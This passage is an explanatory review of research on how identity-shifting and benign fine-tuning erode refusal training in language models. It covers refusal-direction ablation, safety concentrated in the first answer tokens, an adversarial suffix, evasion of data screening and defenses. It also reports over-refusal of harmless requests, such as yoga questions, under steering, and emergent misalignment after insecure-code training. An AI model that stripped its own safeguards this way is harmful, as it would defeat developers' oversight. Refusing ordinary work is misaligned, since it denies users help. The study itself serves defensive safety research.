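# Identity-shifting and benign fine-tuning as tests of where a language model's safety behavior resides

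## What refusal training adds and what each explanation predicts

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are neural networks that generate text. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for instructions on robbing a bank. Anyone who can train the finished model a little further, which is called fine-tuning, may end up with a model that answers these requests.

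Two kinds of fine-tuning can have this effect even when the training data contain nothing harmful. In identity-shifting fine-tuning, the training conversations give the model a new name and have it declare itself obedient. In benign fine-tuning, nobody intends to weaken safety. Some benign datasets, usually Alpaca and Dolly, are instruction-style, with general requests and helpful answers. Others are task-style, with narrow exercises such as the math problems in GSM8K. Researchers measure the damage by harmful compliance, the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfills.

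The model may have lost different things in the two cases. A model that has taken a new name may now be playing a character without the assistant's scruples. A model fine-tuned on cooking tips and trivia has no new name, so a narrower fault seems more likely. Perhaps it still recognizes harm, but recognizing it no longer leads to a refusal.

### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network processes an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that fix its behavior, to predict each next token (a word or a fragment of one). The result is a base model. Later training does not change this basic way of working. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, explains that every chat model continues a sequence of tokens.

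Much of the training text is by and about people, and predicting it takes some grasp of what people want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job. A plausible continuation depends on David's motives and on what Linda does not know. The same network can also continue a politician's speech or a quarrel on a web forum. A base model therefore has no single character of its own and can produce a great many, depending on the preceding text.

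Developers get an assistant out of this repertoire by formatting the input as a dialogue. The chat template is a fixed arrangement of special tokens that mark where each message begins and who it is from. In an example from Hugging Face, the input opens with a system prompt, a standing instruction that tells the chatbot to answer in the style of a pirate. The user's question follows, then a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. Many measurements of refusal use the template's last token because it comes right before the first word of the answer.

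Post-training then adjusts the weights on many such dialogues until the assistant's turns are helpful and accurate. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches refusals. An aligned model is a chat model that has had safety training but no further fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning an aligned model repeats the procedure on a smaller scale. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to some of them. For a square weight matrix with 4,096 rows, a rank-16 correction has about 131,000 adjustable numbers, while the matrix itself has nearly 17 million. The dataset can also be small. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,600 examples per run. With LoRA on Alpaca, that was enough to make the model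 respond to the bank robbery request with a plan instead of a refusal.

### Reading and changing internal states

Almost all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B) called the residual stream. Each layer reads this list and adds to it twice. First an attention module adds information from earlier tokens, then an MLP module (a small network inside the layer) processes the result and adds its output. The values after the last layer determine the probabilities for the next token.

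A direction in the residual stream is a list of numbers, the same length as the model's state there, that stands for some property. Researchers usually find one by subtraction. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) averaged a model's states over 450 harmful requests and subtracted the average over 450 harmless ones. The difference is the refusal direction, which makes a model refuse when present and comply when removed. A persona direction is found the same way, by subtracting the average state when a model shows the opposite of a trait from the average when it shows the trait.

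Suppose the residual stream had only three numbers, h = (5, 0, 2), and the refusal direction was d = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1. The projection of h onto d is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 3, so the state contains three units of refusal. Subtracting 3d, which is (1.8, 2.4, 0), leaves (3.2, −2.4, 2), whose projection onto d is zero. Removing the refusal direction therefore replaces h with h − (h · d)d. Anything perpendicular to d is unchanged, like the third number here. Steering simply adds a multiple of a direction. For example, h + 2d is (6.2, 1.6, 2), whose projection onto d is 5. When two directions both have length 1, the projection of one onto the other is their cosine, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular.

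A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and compares it with a threshold. Researchers fit it on labeled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. Cao and colleagues fitted their probes on the aligned model and then applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. These frozen probes are a stricter test than new ones because they succeed only if the information is still readable with the original weights and threshold, while new probes would succeed if it survived in any linear form. Success with either kind of probe doesn't show that the model uses the information.

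Activation patching is an intervention in which researchers copy an internal state from one run or model into another and observe which behavior follows. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) patched parts of the state between matched requests in the open model OLMo-3. The model's refusals responded to a narrow signal of harm and hardly to the rest of what it represents about right and wrong, while its moral judgments drew on much more of what it represents.

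### What safety training adds

A probe can already separate harmful requests from harmless ones using a base model's internal activations. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 base models, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, with their post-trained counterparts and found that post-training did not systematically improve this separation. They also converted the residual stream into word probabilities before and after each module, and measured how much the module raised the probability of refusal words relative to compliance words. The MLP modules' shift toward refusal on harmful requests, relative to harmless ones, was larger after post-training in all 18 pairs. More of the shift also came from late layers, with the last quarter of the layers supplying a median of 23% of the positive shift before post-training and 64% after it.

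*SafeEvo* (2026) reports that models already refuse between 15% and 48% of harmful queries after pretraining alone. Yet Reblitz-Richardson found that the refusal direction in the finished OLMo-3 has a cosine of only 0.155 with its closest counterpart in the base model. One explanation consistent with both findings is that a base model sometimes refuses because some of the people in its training text would, and safety training then builds a more reliable mechanism for producing the same words. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction, refusals fell from 25% to zero, while the moral judgment score barely changed (0.73 against 0.75). This separation between refusal and moral judgment may not be general, because the starting refusal rate was low and refusals in the study's Llama model drew more broadly on moral content.

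### Four explanations

The **character account** holds that refusals are a trait of the assistant character, so they disappear when the model starts to play a different one. In the general theory from Marks and colleagues, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them. Each further training example is evidence about who the assistant is, so they propose asking of it, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" The theory explains why a model trained only to write insecure code may go on to express a wish to harm people, since the sort of person who would sabotage code might well have that wish. Fine-tuning on a promise of total obedience also fits the theory easily. Alpaca fits less easily, because an ethical assistant would also answer its harmless questions. To explain its effect, one has to assume that an unbroken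 run of helpful answers suggests a more compliant character.

That is more plausible if post-training ties the model only weakly to the assistant character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped 275 roles in the residual streams of three chat models and concluded that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to the assistant's region. Harmless training may also make a model play its characters less consistently without replacing any of them. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer a moral questionnaire repeatedly while playing 100 different people. Fine-tuning on insecure code cut the consistency of the answers by 75% on average, but the control, fine-tuning on secure code, cut it by 60%. Costa and Vicente distinguish this loss of consistency from a shift of the assistant toward another character,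 so a change in how a model plays its roles does not prove that it has adopted a new one.

The **mechanism account** holds that one narrow process fails while the character stays intact. Its best support is the evidence that safety training mainly strengthens a late push toward refusal. If a few layers produce most of that push, ordinary training on how to begin a helpful answer could weaken it without changing the assistant's manners and opinions. Consistent with this account, Marks and colleagues allow that post-training may add something like a "content filter" to a simulation of characters, and they cite studies that found a small share of internal features, some tied to refusal, only in post-trained models.

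Zhong and Li defend a **gating account**, in which the model still computes a refusal, but the active character determines whether that signal reaches the answer. They base this on steering experiments in which a compliant persona suppressed refusals late in the network. If they are right, removing the character's block on the signal should restore refusals without retraining. Under the character account, an obedient character has replaced the assistant, so there need not be any refusal signal left to restore.

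The fourth possibility is **forgetting**, in which new training overwrites what the model had learned about harm. Neural networks do lose old skills this way, but a drop in performance does not always mean the knowledge is gone. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, taught a small model facts about invented people and then trained it on new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. Briefly retraining the model on half of the old questions restored nearly full accuracy on the other half, so the facts must have survived. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, traced a similar collapse to a common shift of all the old representations, which hid the facts without erasing them. Forgetting is a rival to the other three accounts only if the knowledge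 is actually erased, because hidden knowledge is compatible with any of them.

### Where the predictions differ

| | Character | Mechanism | Gating | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model still recognize harm? | Yes | Yes | Yes, and a refusal signal still forms | No, or much less well |
| Does its self-description change? | Yes, toward a more obedient character | No, it still describes an assistant that refuses | Yes, if a new character is what blocks refusals | No consistent change |
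| Do traits unrelated to refusal change? | Yes, in ways that suit the new character | No | Yes, to the extent that the character changes | Unpracticed skills decay, with no common theme |
| Does the loss depend on the prompt? | Yes, cues for the old assistant bring refusals back | Little | Yes, a prompt can open or close the gate | No |
| What repair restores refusals? | Restoring the assistant's character, even without examples of refusal | Restoring the refusal direction or retraining on a few refusals | Removing the persona direction late in the network | Teaching the model again, with broad data, what is harmful |

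Some of these tests are weaker than they look. Identity-shifting data train the model directly to give a new name, so if it gives that name afterwards, this shows only that it learned what it was trained to say. Changes in traits that the data didn't train are better evidence of a new character.

Easy repairs are also ambiguous evidence. Zheng and colleagues used ten identity-shifting examples to take Llama-2-7B-Chat from refusing every harmful test request to refusing none, and ten examples of refusal restored the refusal rate to about 99%. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports similar repairs after benign fine-tuning, and a partial recovery from a fixed prefix with no training. Ten examples are far too few to reteach a model what is harmful, so simple forgetting is a poor explanation. But they could have either repaired a mechanism or led the model to see the assistant as someone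 who refuses again. A more specific repair would be more informative. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes copying the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned model's weights, a repair that fits the mechanism explanation.

### Why recognition of harm does not settle the matter

Cao and colleagues tested directly whether fine-tuned models still recognize harmful requests. Their frozen probes, applied at the last token of the request, separated harmful from harmless requests about as well in all 138 fine-tuned models as in the aligned ones, even though some fine-tuned models complied with most of the harmful requests. This is strong evidence against forgetting, at least of the distinction the probes detect.

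Intact recognition of harm does not show that the assistant is intact and only its refusal mechanism has broken, because a character that does not care about harm can still recognize it. A swindler in a novel knows that he is cheating his victims, and an author who could not tell fraud from honest trade would write him badly. Similarly, a model that plays an obedient agent without scruples may represent a request as harmful just as clearly as the assistant did, and still fulfill it. The character, mechanism and gating accounts all predict intact recognition.

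The answer may also differ between the two kinds of fine-tuning. Identity-shifting data, which gives the model a new name and has it vow obedience, could change the model's character, while benign data such as Alpaca could weaken a refusal mechanism. Harmful compliance would rise in both cases. An experiment that supports one explanation for one kind of data therefore does not settle the question for the other.

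## Removing a single refusal direction, and safety in the first words of an answer

The mechanism account is plausible only if refusals depend on something narrow enough for a little harmless training to break. Researchers have found one candidate in the residual stream and another in the first few words of the answer.

### One direction in 13 chat models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. For every layer and every template token that follows the request, they computed the difference-in-means of the states h for 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests:

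r = (1/128) Σ h(harmful request) − (1/128) Σ h(harmless request).

Whatever the two sets have in common cancels out. From these candidates, Arditi and colleagues kept the direction that controlled refusals best without much effect on harmless requests. They excluded directions from the last fifth of the layers, which might represent only the opening words of a refusal.

Removing this direction from the residual stream stopped nearly all refusals. In Llama-3 8B, the share of answers with a typical refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a separate safety model classed as safe fell from 97% to 15%. The safe share remained higher because an answer can be safe without being a refusal. For example, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, one modified model explained that it is round.

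Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous, and called a list of verbs illegal and unethical. A model without the direction could still repeat a standard refusal sentence when asked to, so the direction does more than switch particular phrases on and off.

General ability hardly changed. Llama-3 70B went from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on GSM8K. The largest loss on these tests was 6.3 points, for Qwen 7B on GSM8K. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B disputed the premise, while the modified one suggested reasons for the secrecy. Removing the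 direction may therefore also make a model less likely to contradict the user. The side effects are small partly because Arditi and colleagues rejected directions whose removal noticeably changed how a model responds to harmless requests.

In the Llama-2 models, the result depended heavily on the system prompt. With the direction removed and no system prompt, Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of the harmful requests in a standard test. With its default system prompt, which includes an instruction to be safe and ethical, it complied with only 22.6%. Qwen 7B complied with more than 70% with or without a system prompt, even when given Llama-2's prompt. At least in Llama-2, an instruction can produce refusals without the removed direction. This counts against the simplest form of the mechanism account, under which the prompt should matter little.

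### Several directions with a common core

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that many directions can play the same role. Instead of averaging states, they used an optimization procedure to search for directions that stop refusals when removed, cause them when added, and leave harmless answers alone. They then looked for whole sets of such directions, called concept cones. A cone consists of all the combinations

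λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0,

where the b's are perpendicular directions. If b₁ and b₂ span a refusal cone, an equal mixture of the two controls refusals, and so does a mixture of nine parts to one. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The directions became less reliable as the number of dimensions grew, especially in the smaller Qwen models.

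Several perpendicular directions might still belong to one mechanism, because later layers can mix them. Removing one refusal direction did weaken a perpendicular one later in the network. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore set a stricter condition: removing either direction must leave the expression of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions in each model came close to meeting it. In Gemma 2 2B, removing each additional direction stopped more refusals, and removing four together stopped more than removing the difference-in-means direction. This is good evidence for more than one mechanism, although this kind of search can also find directions that a model rarely uses.

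Removing these directions also did less damage to truthfulness. In Gemma 2 2B, the TruthfulQA score fell from 55.8 to 47.8 when the researchers removed the averaged direction, but only to 51.4 when they removed the one found by search. Across models, the loss was about 40% smaller. Some of the damage that Arditi and colleagues saw therefore came from an imprecise direction rather than from the loss of refusals.

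*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, some of which have nothing to do with safety, such as refusals of requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, and the safety-related directions were the most similar to one another. Yet steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core of internal features shared by every kind of refusal, plus others that shape how each kind is worded. If this is right, refusal involves more than one direction but may still have a narrow part whose failure would affect every kind at once.

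### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Difference-in-means compares harmful requests, which the model mostly refuses, with harmless ones, which it mostly answers. The resulting direction could therefore represent harm, refusal or a mixture, and Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know which. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked at harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses, since harm and refusal do not occur together in these cases.

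Zhao and colleagues found that, at the last token of the request, the model's states for harmful requests resembled one another whether or not it went on to refuse them. At the last token of the chat template, the states for harmful requests that the model would answer resembled those for harmless requests. The earlier states thus reflect whether the request is harmful, and the later ones reflect whether the model will refuse it.

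The model might change its assessment of harm between the two tokens. To test this, Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the template. In Llama 2, the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. The researchers then asked models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes. For a request about baking a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

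The cake example is weak evidence about the refusal direction, because "No" is also a natural way to refuse. A request about making a bomb is more informative, because adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly", which was correct, to "No". A direction that represented harm would have made "Certainly" more likely, so this one seems to push toward the words of a refusal whatever the question. The one-word answer doesn't show whether the model still internally represented the bomb request as harmful.

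The distinction may also explain some conflicting results about base models. Arditi and colleagues found that harmful requests project strongly onto the chat model's refusal direction even in the base model, and concluded that safety training reuses an existing direction. But in a case study in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), removing a direction computed from the base model did not stop Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from refusing, while removing the chat model's own direction did. Both results make sense if the base model already represents harm and safety training connects that representation to refusal. A difference-in-means direction from the chat model would then contain both a harm component and a refusal component.

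Such a connection could break while the model still recognizes harm. Zhao and colleagues observed this when they fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests and the internal signal of harm barely changed. As a remedy, *HARC* (2026) proposes a fine-tuning method that ties the two directions more closely.

### Why removal does not explain fine-tuning

Removing the refusal direction stops a model from refusing. This shows that refusals normally depend on that direction, but not why a fine-tuned model has stopped refusing. Fine-tuning might weaken the direction itself, the signals that feed into it, or the later layers that turn it into words. It might also give the model a character that has no inclination to refuse, leaving the direction intact but inactive.

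Refusals can fail in more than one way. Arditi and colleagues studied a meaningless string of text that stops Qwen 1.8B from refusing a harmful request when added after it. The string drew the model's attention away from the request, so the refusal direction stayed weak without any change to the weights. Zhong and Li suppressed refusals in Llama with a compliant persona direction. Its cosine with the refusal direction was only −0.18, so it did not work simply by canceling the refusal direction.

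Arditi and colleagues also compared removing the refusal direction with fine-tuning the model on 243 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Llama-3 8B refused 1% of harmful requests after removal and none after fine-tuning, but the two versions differed on other text. The error in predicting Alpaca's answers was 1.91 for the original model, 1.94 after removal and 1.63 after fine-tuning, probably because the new training answers resembled Alpaca's. Fine-tuning had therefore changed more than refusals, and the refusal rate alone cannot show which of these changes lowered it. Finding out requires measurements inside fine-tuned models. Cao and colleagues made such measurements and found that benign fine-tuning mainly alters the signal at the template's last token.

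The experiment also doesn't show that the assistant's other values lie along the refusal direction. Tests of academic knowledge and arithmetic provide little evidence about values, and Reblitz-Richardson found that removing the direction barely changed OLMo-3's moral judgments. The assistant character could even act on its scruples through this direction, in which case removing it would stop the refusals but leave the scruples in place. The character account is therefore compatible with everything Arditi and colleagues found. Their results do rule out a version in which refusals are spread so widely through the character that no small change could remove them.

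### Safety in the first few tokens

A model computes the first token of its answer from its state at the template's last token, where Zhao and colleagues located the refusal signal. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied the same point through the model's output probabilities in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They used 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 judge whether the answers were harmful.

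Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to a set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests, but to only 2.1% when its answer had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model has learned from ordinary text that people who write those words rarely go on to help. Safety training could therefore make a model pass safety tests by changing little more than the first few words of its answers.

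To see whether it does, Qi and colleagues compared the aligned model with its base model one token at a time. They took a harmful answer to each request and, at every position, gave both models the request and the answer up to that point. The Kullback–Leibler divergence then measures how much the predictions for the next token differ:

D = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)],

where the sum runs over all possible tokens v, and p and q are their probabilities in the aligned and the base model. Suppose only "I" and "Step" were possible as a first token. If the aligned model gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the base model the reverse, D would be 0.9 × log 9 + 0.1 × log (1/9), or about 1.76. If both models gave the same probabilities, D would be 0. For both the Llama and the Gemma models, the divergence was far higher at the first few tokens than later in the answer.

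An aligned model therefore has little protection once an answer has started badly. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training data. People do not normally write answers that begin to help with a crime and then refuse, and a model that always opens with a refusal never generates such answers to learn from.

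Different training can extend safety further into the answer. After Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 artificial examples that switch from a harmful beginning to a refusal, the 42.1% figure fell to 2.8%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that presenting the training examples in a better order also helps, raising the average suppression of unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 from 3.3 with a standard method to 9.0.

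A model partway through a harmful answer still represents it as harmful, but ordinarily does not act on this. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. The model's internal states at these tokens separated harmful from harmless content more clearly the further the answer had gone.

### What fine-tuning does to the first tokens

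If safety depends on a few tokens, fine-tuning should be able to undo it quickly. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens.

Harmless data had a similar, weaker effect. Qi and colleagues used Samsum, a set of dialogues to summarize, and SQL Create Context, a set of questions to turn into database queries. Most of the damage came in the first ten updates, which raised the share of harmful answers to 22.1% with Samsum and 13.6% with SQL Create Context. Hundreds more updates raised it only to 25.5% and 14.9%. The training signal was again strongest at the first tokens. An aligned model assigns high probability to openings like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the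 answers in these datasets start directly with the summary or the query. Qi and colleagues suggest that the large updates needed to change these harmless openings also weaken the model's tendency to open with a refusal.

This would be a purely mechanical accident, with no new character involved. To test whether the first tokens matter as much as they seem to, Qi and colleagues changed the training so that those tokens could not move far from the aligned model's predictions. Normally every token in a training answer has full weight. In the constrained version, the weight of a token is

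w = 2 / (1 + (p_new / p_old)^β),

where p_old is the probability that the aligned model gave this token and p_new is its probability in the model under training. At the start the two are equal and w is 1. As the new model comes to favor the token, w shrinks, and a larger β makes it shrink faster. Once a token has become ten times as likely, w is about 0.89 for β = 0.1 but only 0.02 for β = 2. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

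They also began the constrained training with a warm-up of ten updates, during which the step size gradually increased. Because the warm-up alone might protect refusals, they also tested the constraint and the warm-up separately. The table shows the percentage of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers that were harmful.

| Training data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Warm-up only | Constraint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
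| Harmful requests with compliant answers | 88.9 | 89.4 | 29.1 | 4.6 |
| Identity-shifting | 79.5 | 44.8 | 69.6 | 8.1 |
| Samsum (summaries) | 23.4 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 3.2 |
| SQL Create Context (database queries) | 15.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |

With both measures, the model kept most of its refusals and learned the benign tasks almost as well as with ordinary fine-tuning. It scored 50.1 on summaries, compared with 51.7 after ordinary fine-tuning. The focus on early tokens was important because a strong constraint on the whole answer also preserved refusals but prevented the model from learning, and accuracy on GSM8K dropped to 2.1%.

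For the benign datasets, however, the warm-up alone provided nearly all the protection. The damage from these datasets seems to come mainly from a few oversized steps at the start of training, which fits an accident better than a gradual change of character. This evidence is limited to one model, since the same datasets barely affected Gemma's refusals even without protection.

Identity-shifting data were harder to defend against. Neither measure was enough by itself, and the warm-up alone still left 44.8% of the answers harmful. The same contrast appeared when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model they had taught to recover from harmful beginnings. Fine-tuning on summaries raised its share of harmful answers to only 2.1%, but identity-shifting data raised it to 53.9%. One possible reason is that training a model to vow obedience changes more than the opening words of its answers. Another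 is repetition, since the model saw each identity-shifting example 25 times and each benign example only three times.

The success of the combined protection does not show which of these explanations is correct. The identity-shifting examples train the model to begin every answer with a fixed phrase of assent, and a constraint on the first five tokens makes this phrase hard to learn. A model that had become an obedient agent might still refuse if its answers began with "I cannot", just as the base model did when it had to start with an apology. Qi and colleagues measured whether the answers were harmful, so the protected model may still have taken on the new identity.

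## The 2023 experiments: a new obedient identity and ordinary instruction data

The identity-shifting examples that were hard to defend against in 2024 came from an earlier paper with the same lead author, Xiangyu Qi. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on identity-shifting data and, in separate runs, on benign data. Refusals weakened in both cases, but the comparison is hard to interpret because the runs differed in much more than the model's identity.

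### Measuring harmful compliance

One model was OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI kept its weights secret but let customers upload training data and choose the number of epochs, or passes through the data. The other was Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose weights are public. In the main experiments, Qi and colleagues trained all of Llama-2's weights.

Qi's team tested the models on 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories based on the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. The categories include malware, fraud and physical harm. OpenAI's policy also restricted medical advice, legal advice and high-risk government decisions, but the team left these out because the original models already answered most such requests.

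GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (fully carries out the request). The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5. This is stricter than counting every answer without a refusal phrase as harmful, because some of those answers are harmless.

Four of the researchers scored 400 answers themselves to check GPT-4's judgments. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

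where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ the rate that chance alone would produce. If two judges agree on 90% of answers and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.8. Between GPT-4 and the researchers, κ was 0.54 on the five-point scale and 0.79 for the simpler distinction between harmful and harmless answers. GPT-4 was therefore better at recognizing harm than at grading it. Grading errors could shift a harmfulness rate somewhat, but they can't explain a rise from 0% to more than 80%.

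### Ten examples and whole datasets

The identity-shifting data contained only ten short conversations. In half of them, the model takes a new name and describes itself as an agent that obeys absolutely and applies no principles of its own. In the other half, it carries out harmless requests and begins each answer with the same phrase of agreement. Qi and colleagues wrote these examples to find out whether companies could protect their models by screening customers' training data for harmful content. The screening tools they tried flagged none of the ten.

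GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate rose from 0% to 7.3% after three passes through the data, 49.1% after five, and 87.3% after ten. Llama-2's rate rose faster at first, from 0% to 54.2% after three passes and 72.1% after five, then fell slightly to 68.2% after ten.

For the benign runs, Qi's team used nearly all of Alpaca and Dolly. They removed 1,902 safety-related examples from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly to imitate a developer who takes no safety precautions. The models therefore saw few if any refusals in training, which may have made the damage worse. The table shows harmfulness rates before and after fine-tuning, and the results for ten explicitly harmful examples.

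| Training data | Examples | Passes | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity-shifting | 10 | 10 for GPT-3.5, 5 for Llama-2 | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca | about 50,000 | 1 | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 14,624 | 1 | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| Explicitly harmful | 10 | 5 | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, which Qi and colleagues used both before and after fine-tuning.

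People often cite this paper for the finding that a few examples can undo safety training, which held for the identity-shifting data and the explicitly harmful data. The damage from the benign data was smaller and came from thousands of examples. For Llama-2, five passes through the identity-shifting data amounted to five weight updates, while one pass through Alpaca took about 390.

Part of the gap came from the training settings. The identity-shifting runs used a step size two and a half times as large as the benign runs. When Qi's team trained Llama-2 on Alpaca with the larger step size, the harmfulness rate was 34.2%, compared with 16.1% at the smaller one, and smaller batches raised it further, to as much as 46.4%. This fits the evidence from 2024 that overly large early steps cause much of the damage in benign fine-tuning. Even so, Alpaca never raised the harmfulness rate as much as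 the ten identity-shifting examples did.

GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate fell with more passes through Alpaca, from 31.8% after one pass to 27.3% after three and 23.0% after five. Qi's team suggest that the overtrained model had become worse at writing harmful answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because the share of answers without a refusal phrase also fell, from 44.6% to 37.3%, which suggests that some refusals had returned.

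In both models and with every benign dataset, fine-tuning weakened refusals most for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning. Qi and colleagues suspect that safety training had covered these categories less thoroughly. If so, the pattern fits the mechanism account, since the weakest refusals would fail first. But it could also fit a change of character, since a slightly more compliant assistant might agree to write campaign leaflets long before it agreed to help with violence.

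Besides weakening refusals, fine-tuning on the ten identity-shifting examples lowered GPT-3.5's score on MT-Bench, a test of general ability scored from 1 to 10, from 8.00 to 6.62. Fine-tuning on 50,000 Alpaca examples lowered it about as much, to 6.68, while 100 explicitly harmful examples lowered it only to 7.46. The drop from the identity-shifting examples is larger than one would expect if they had disabled only a narrow refusal mechanism. But it is also weak evidence of a new character, because the ten examples contain very brief answers, and a model that has learned to be brief may score worse on general questions.

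The choice of test requests affected the size of the gap between identity-shifting and Alpaca fine-tuning. On AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, Qi's team counted any answer without a refusal phrase as compliance. Llama-2 complied with 93.9% of the requests after identity-shifting fine-tuning and 5.2% after fine-tuning on Alpaca. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 86.9% and 20.2%.

### Do the results hold for other models?

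Later researchers have repeated both kinds of fine-tuning, mostly to test defenses. In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) did the safety training themselves on two base models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, so that they could vary the amount. They used pairs of answers in which people had marked one as more helpful or less harmful. Before further fine-tuning, none of the models complied with any of the 100 test requests from AdvBench. The table shows the percentage they fulfilled afterwards.

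| Model | Safety training examples | After GSM8K | After Alpaca | After identity-shifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 22,500 | 47 | 69 | 69.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 65,600 | 11 | 32 | 84.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22,500 | 12 | 80 | 48.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 65,600 | 22 | 69 | 36.6 |

Additional safety training protected Llama-2 much better against benign data but did not help against identity-shifting data, which would make sense if the two kinds of data damaged different things. In Mistral, however, the benign Alpaca data did more damage than the identity-shifting examples, and more safety training helped a little against both. So although identity-shifting data had the larger effect in the 2023 experiments, this is not a general rule.

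Perin and colleagues also tested a defense that strengthens the weight changes made by safety training. If ΔW is the difference between a weight matrix after and before this training, the new matrix is

W_new = W_base + ΔW + αP(ΔW),

where P keeps only the few strongest components of ΔW and α sets how much of them to add. In the more heavily trained Llama-2, this reduced harmful compliance from 32% to 9% after Alpaca and from 84.3% to 42.3% after identity-shifting. In the corresponding Mistral model, it had almost no effect after Alpaca (69% to 66%) but nearly eliminated the damage from identity-shifting (36.6% to 3.3%). The defense thus does not consistently separate the two kinds of damage.

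Xie, Song and Luo (2025) tested newer models in *Attack via Overfitting* and also found that the effect of the ten identity-shifting examples depends on their order. With the examples in random order, GPT-4.1 fulfilled 16% of harmful requests after identity-shifting fine-tuning and 38% after fine-tuning on Alpaca. For Qwen3-8B, also from 2025, the figures were 48% and 40%. Across ten models, the rate ranged from 36% to 42% after Alpaca and from 11% to 50% after identity-shifting fine-tuning, which generally had less effect on stronger models. The random order may have understated the effect of the identity-shifting data. Ordinary instruction data still remained a problem for models much more capable than GPT-3.5, though these models are well behind the best of late 2026.

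### What the identity-shifting data combine

The name "identity-shifting" suggests an explanation, but the ten examples combine at least four things that could weaken refusals:

- a new name
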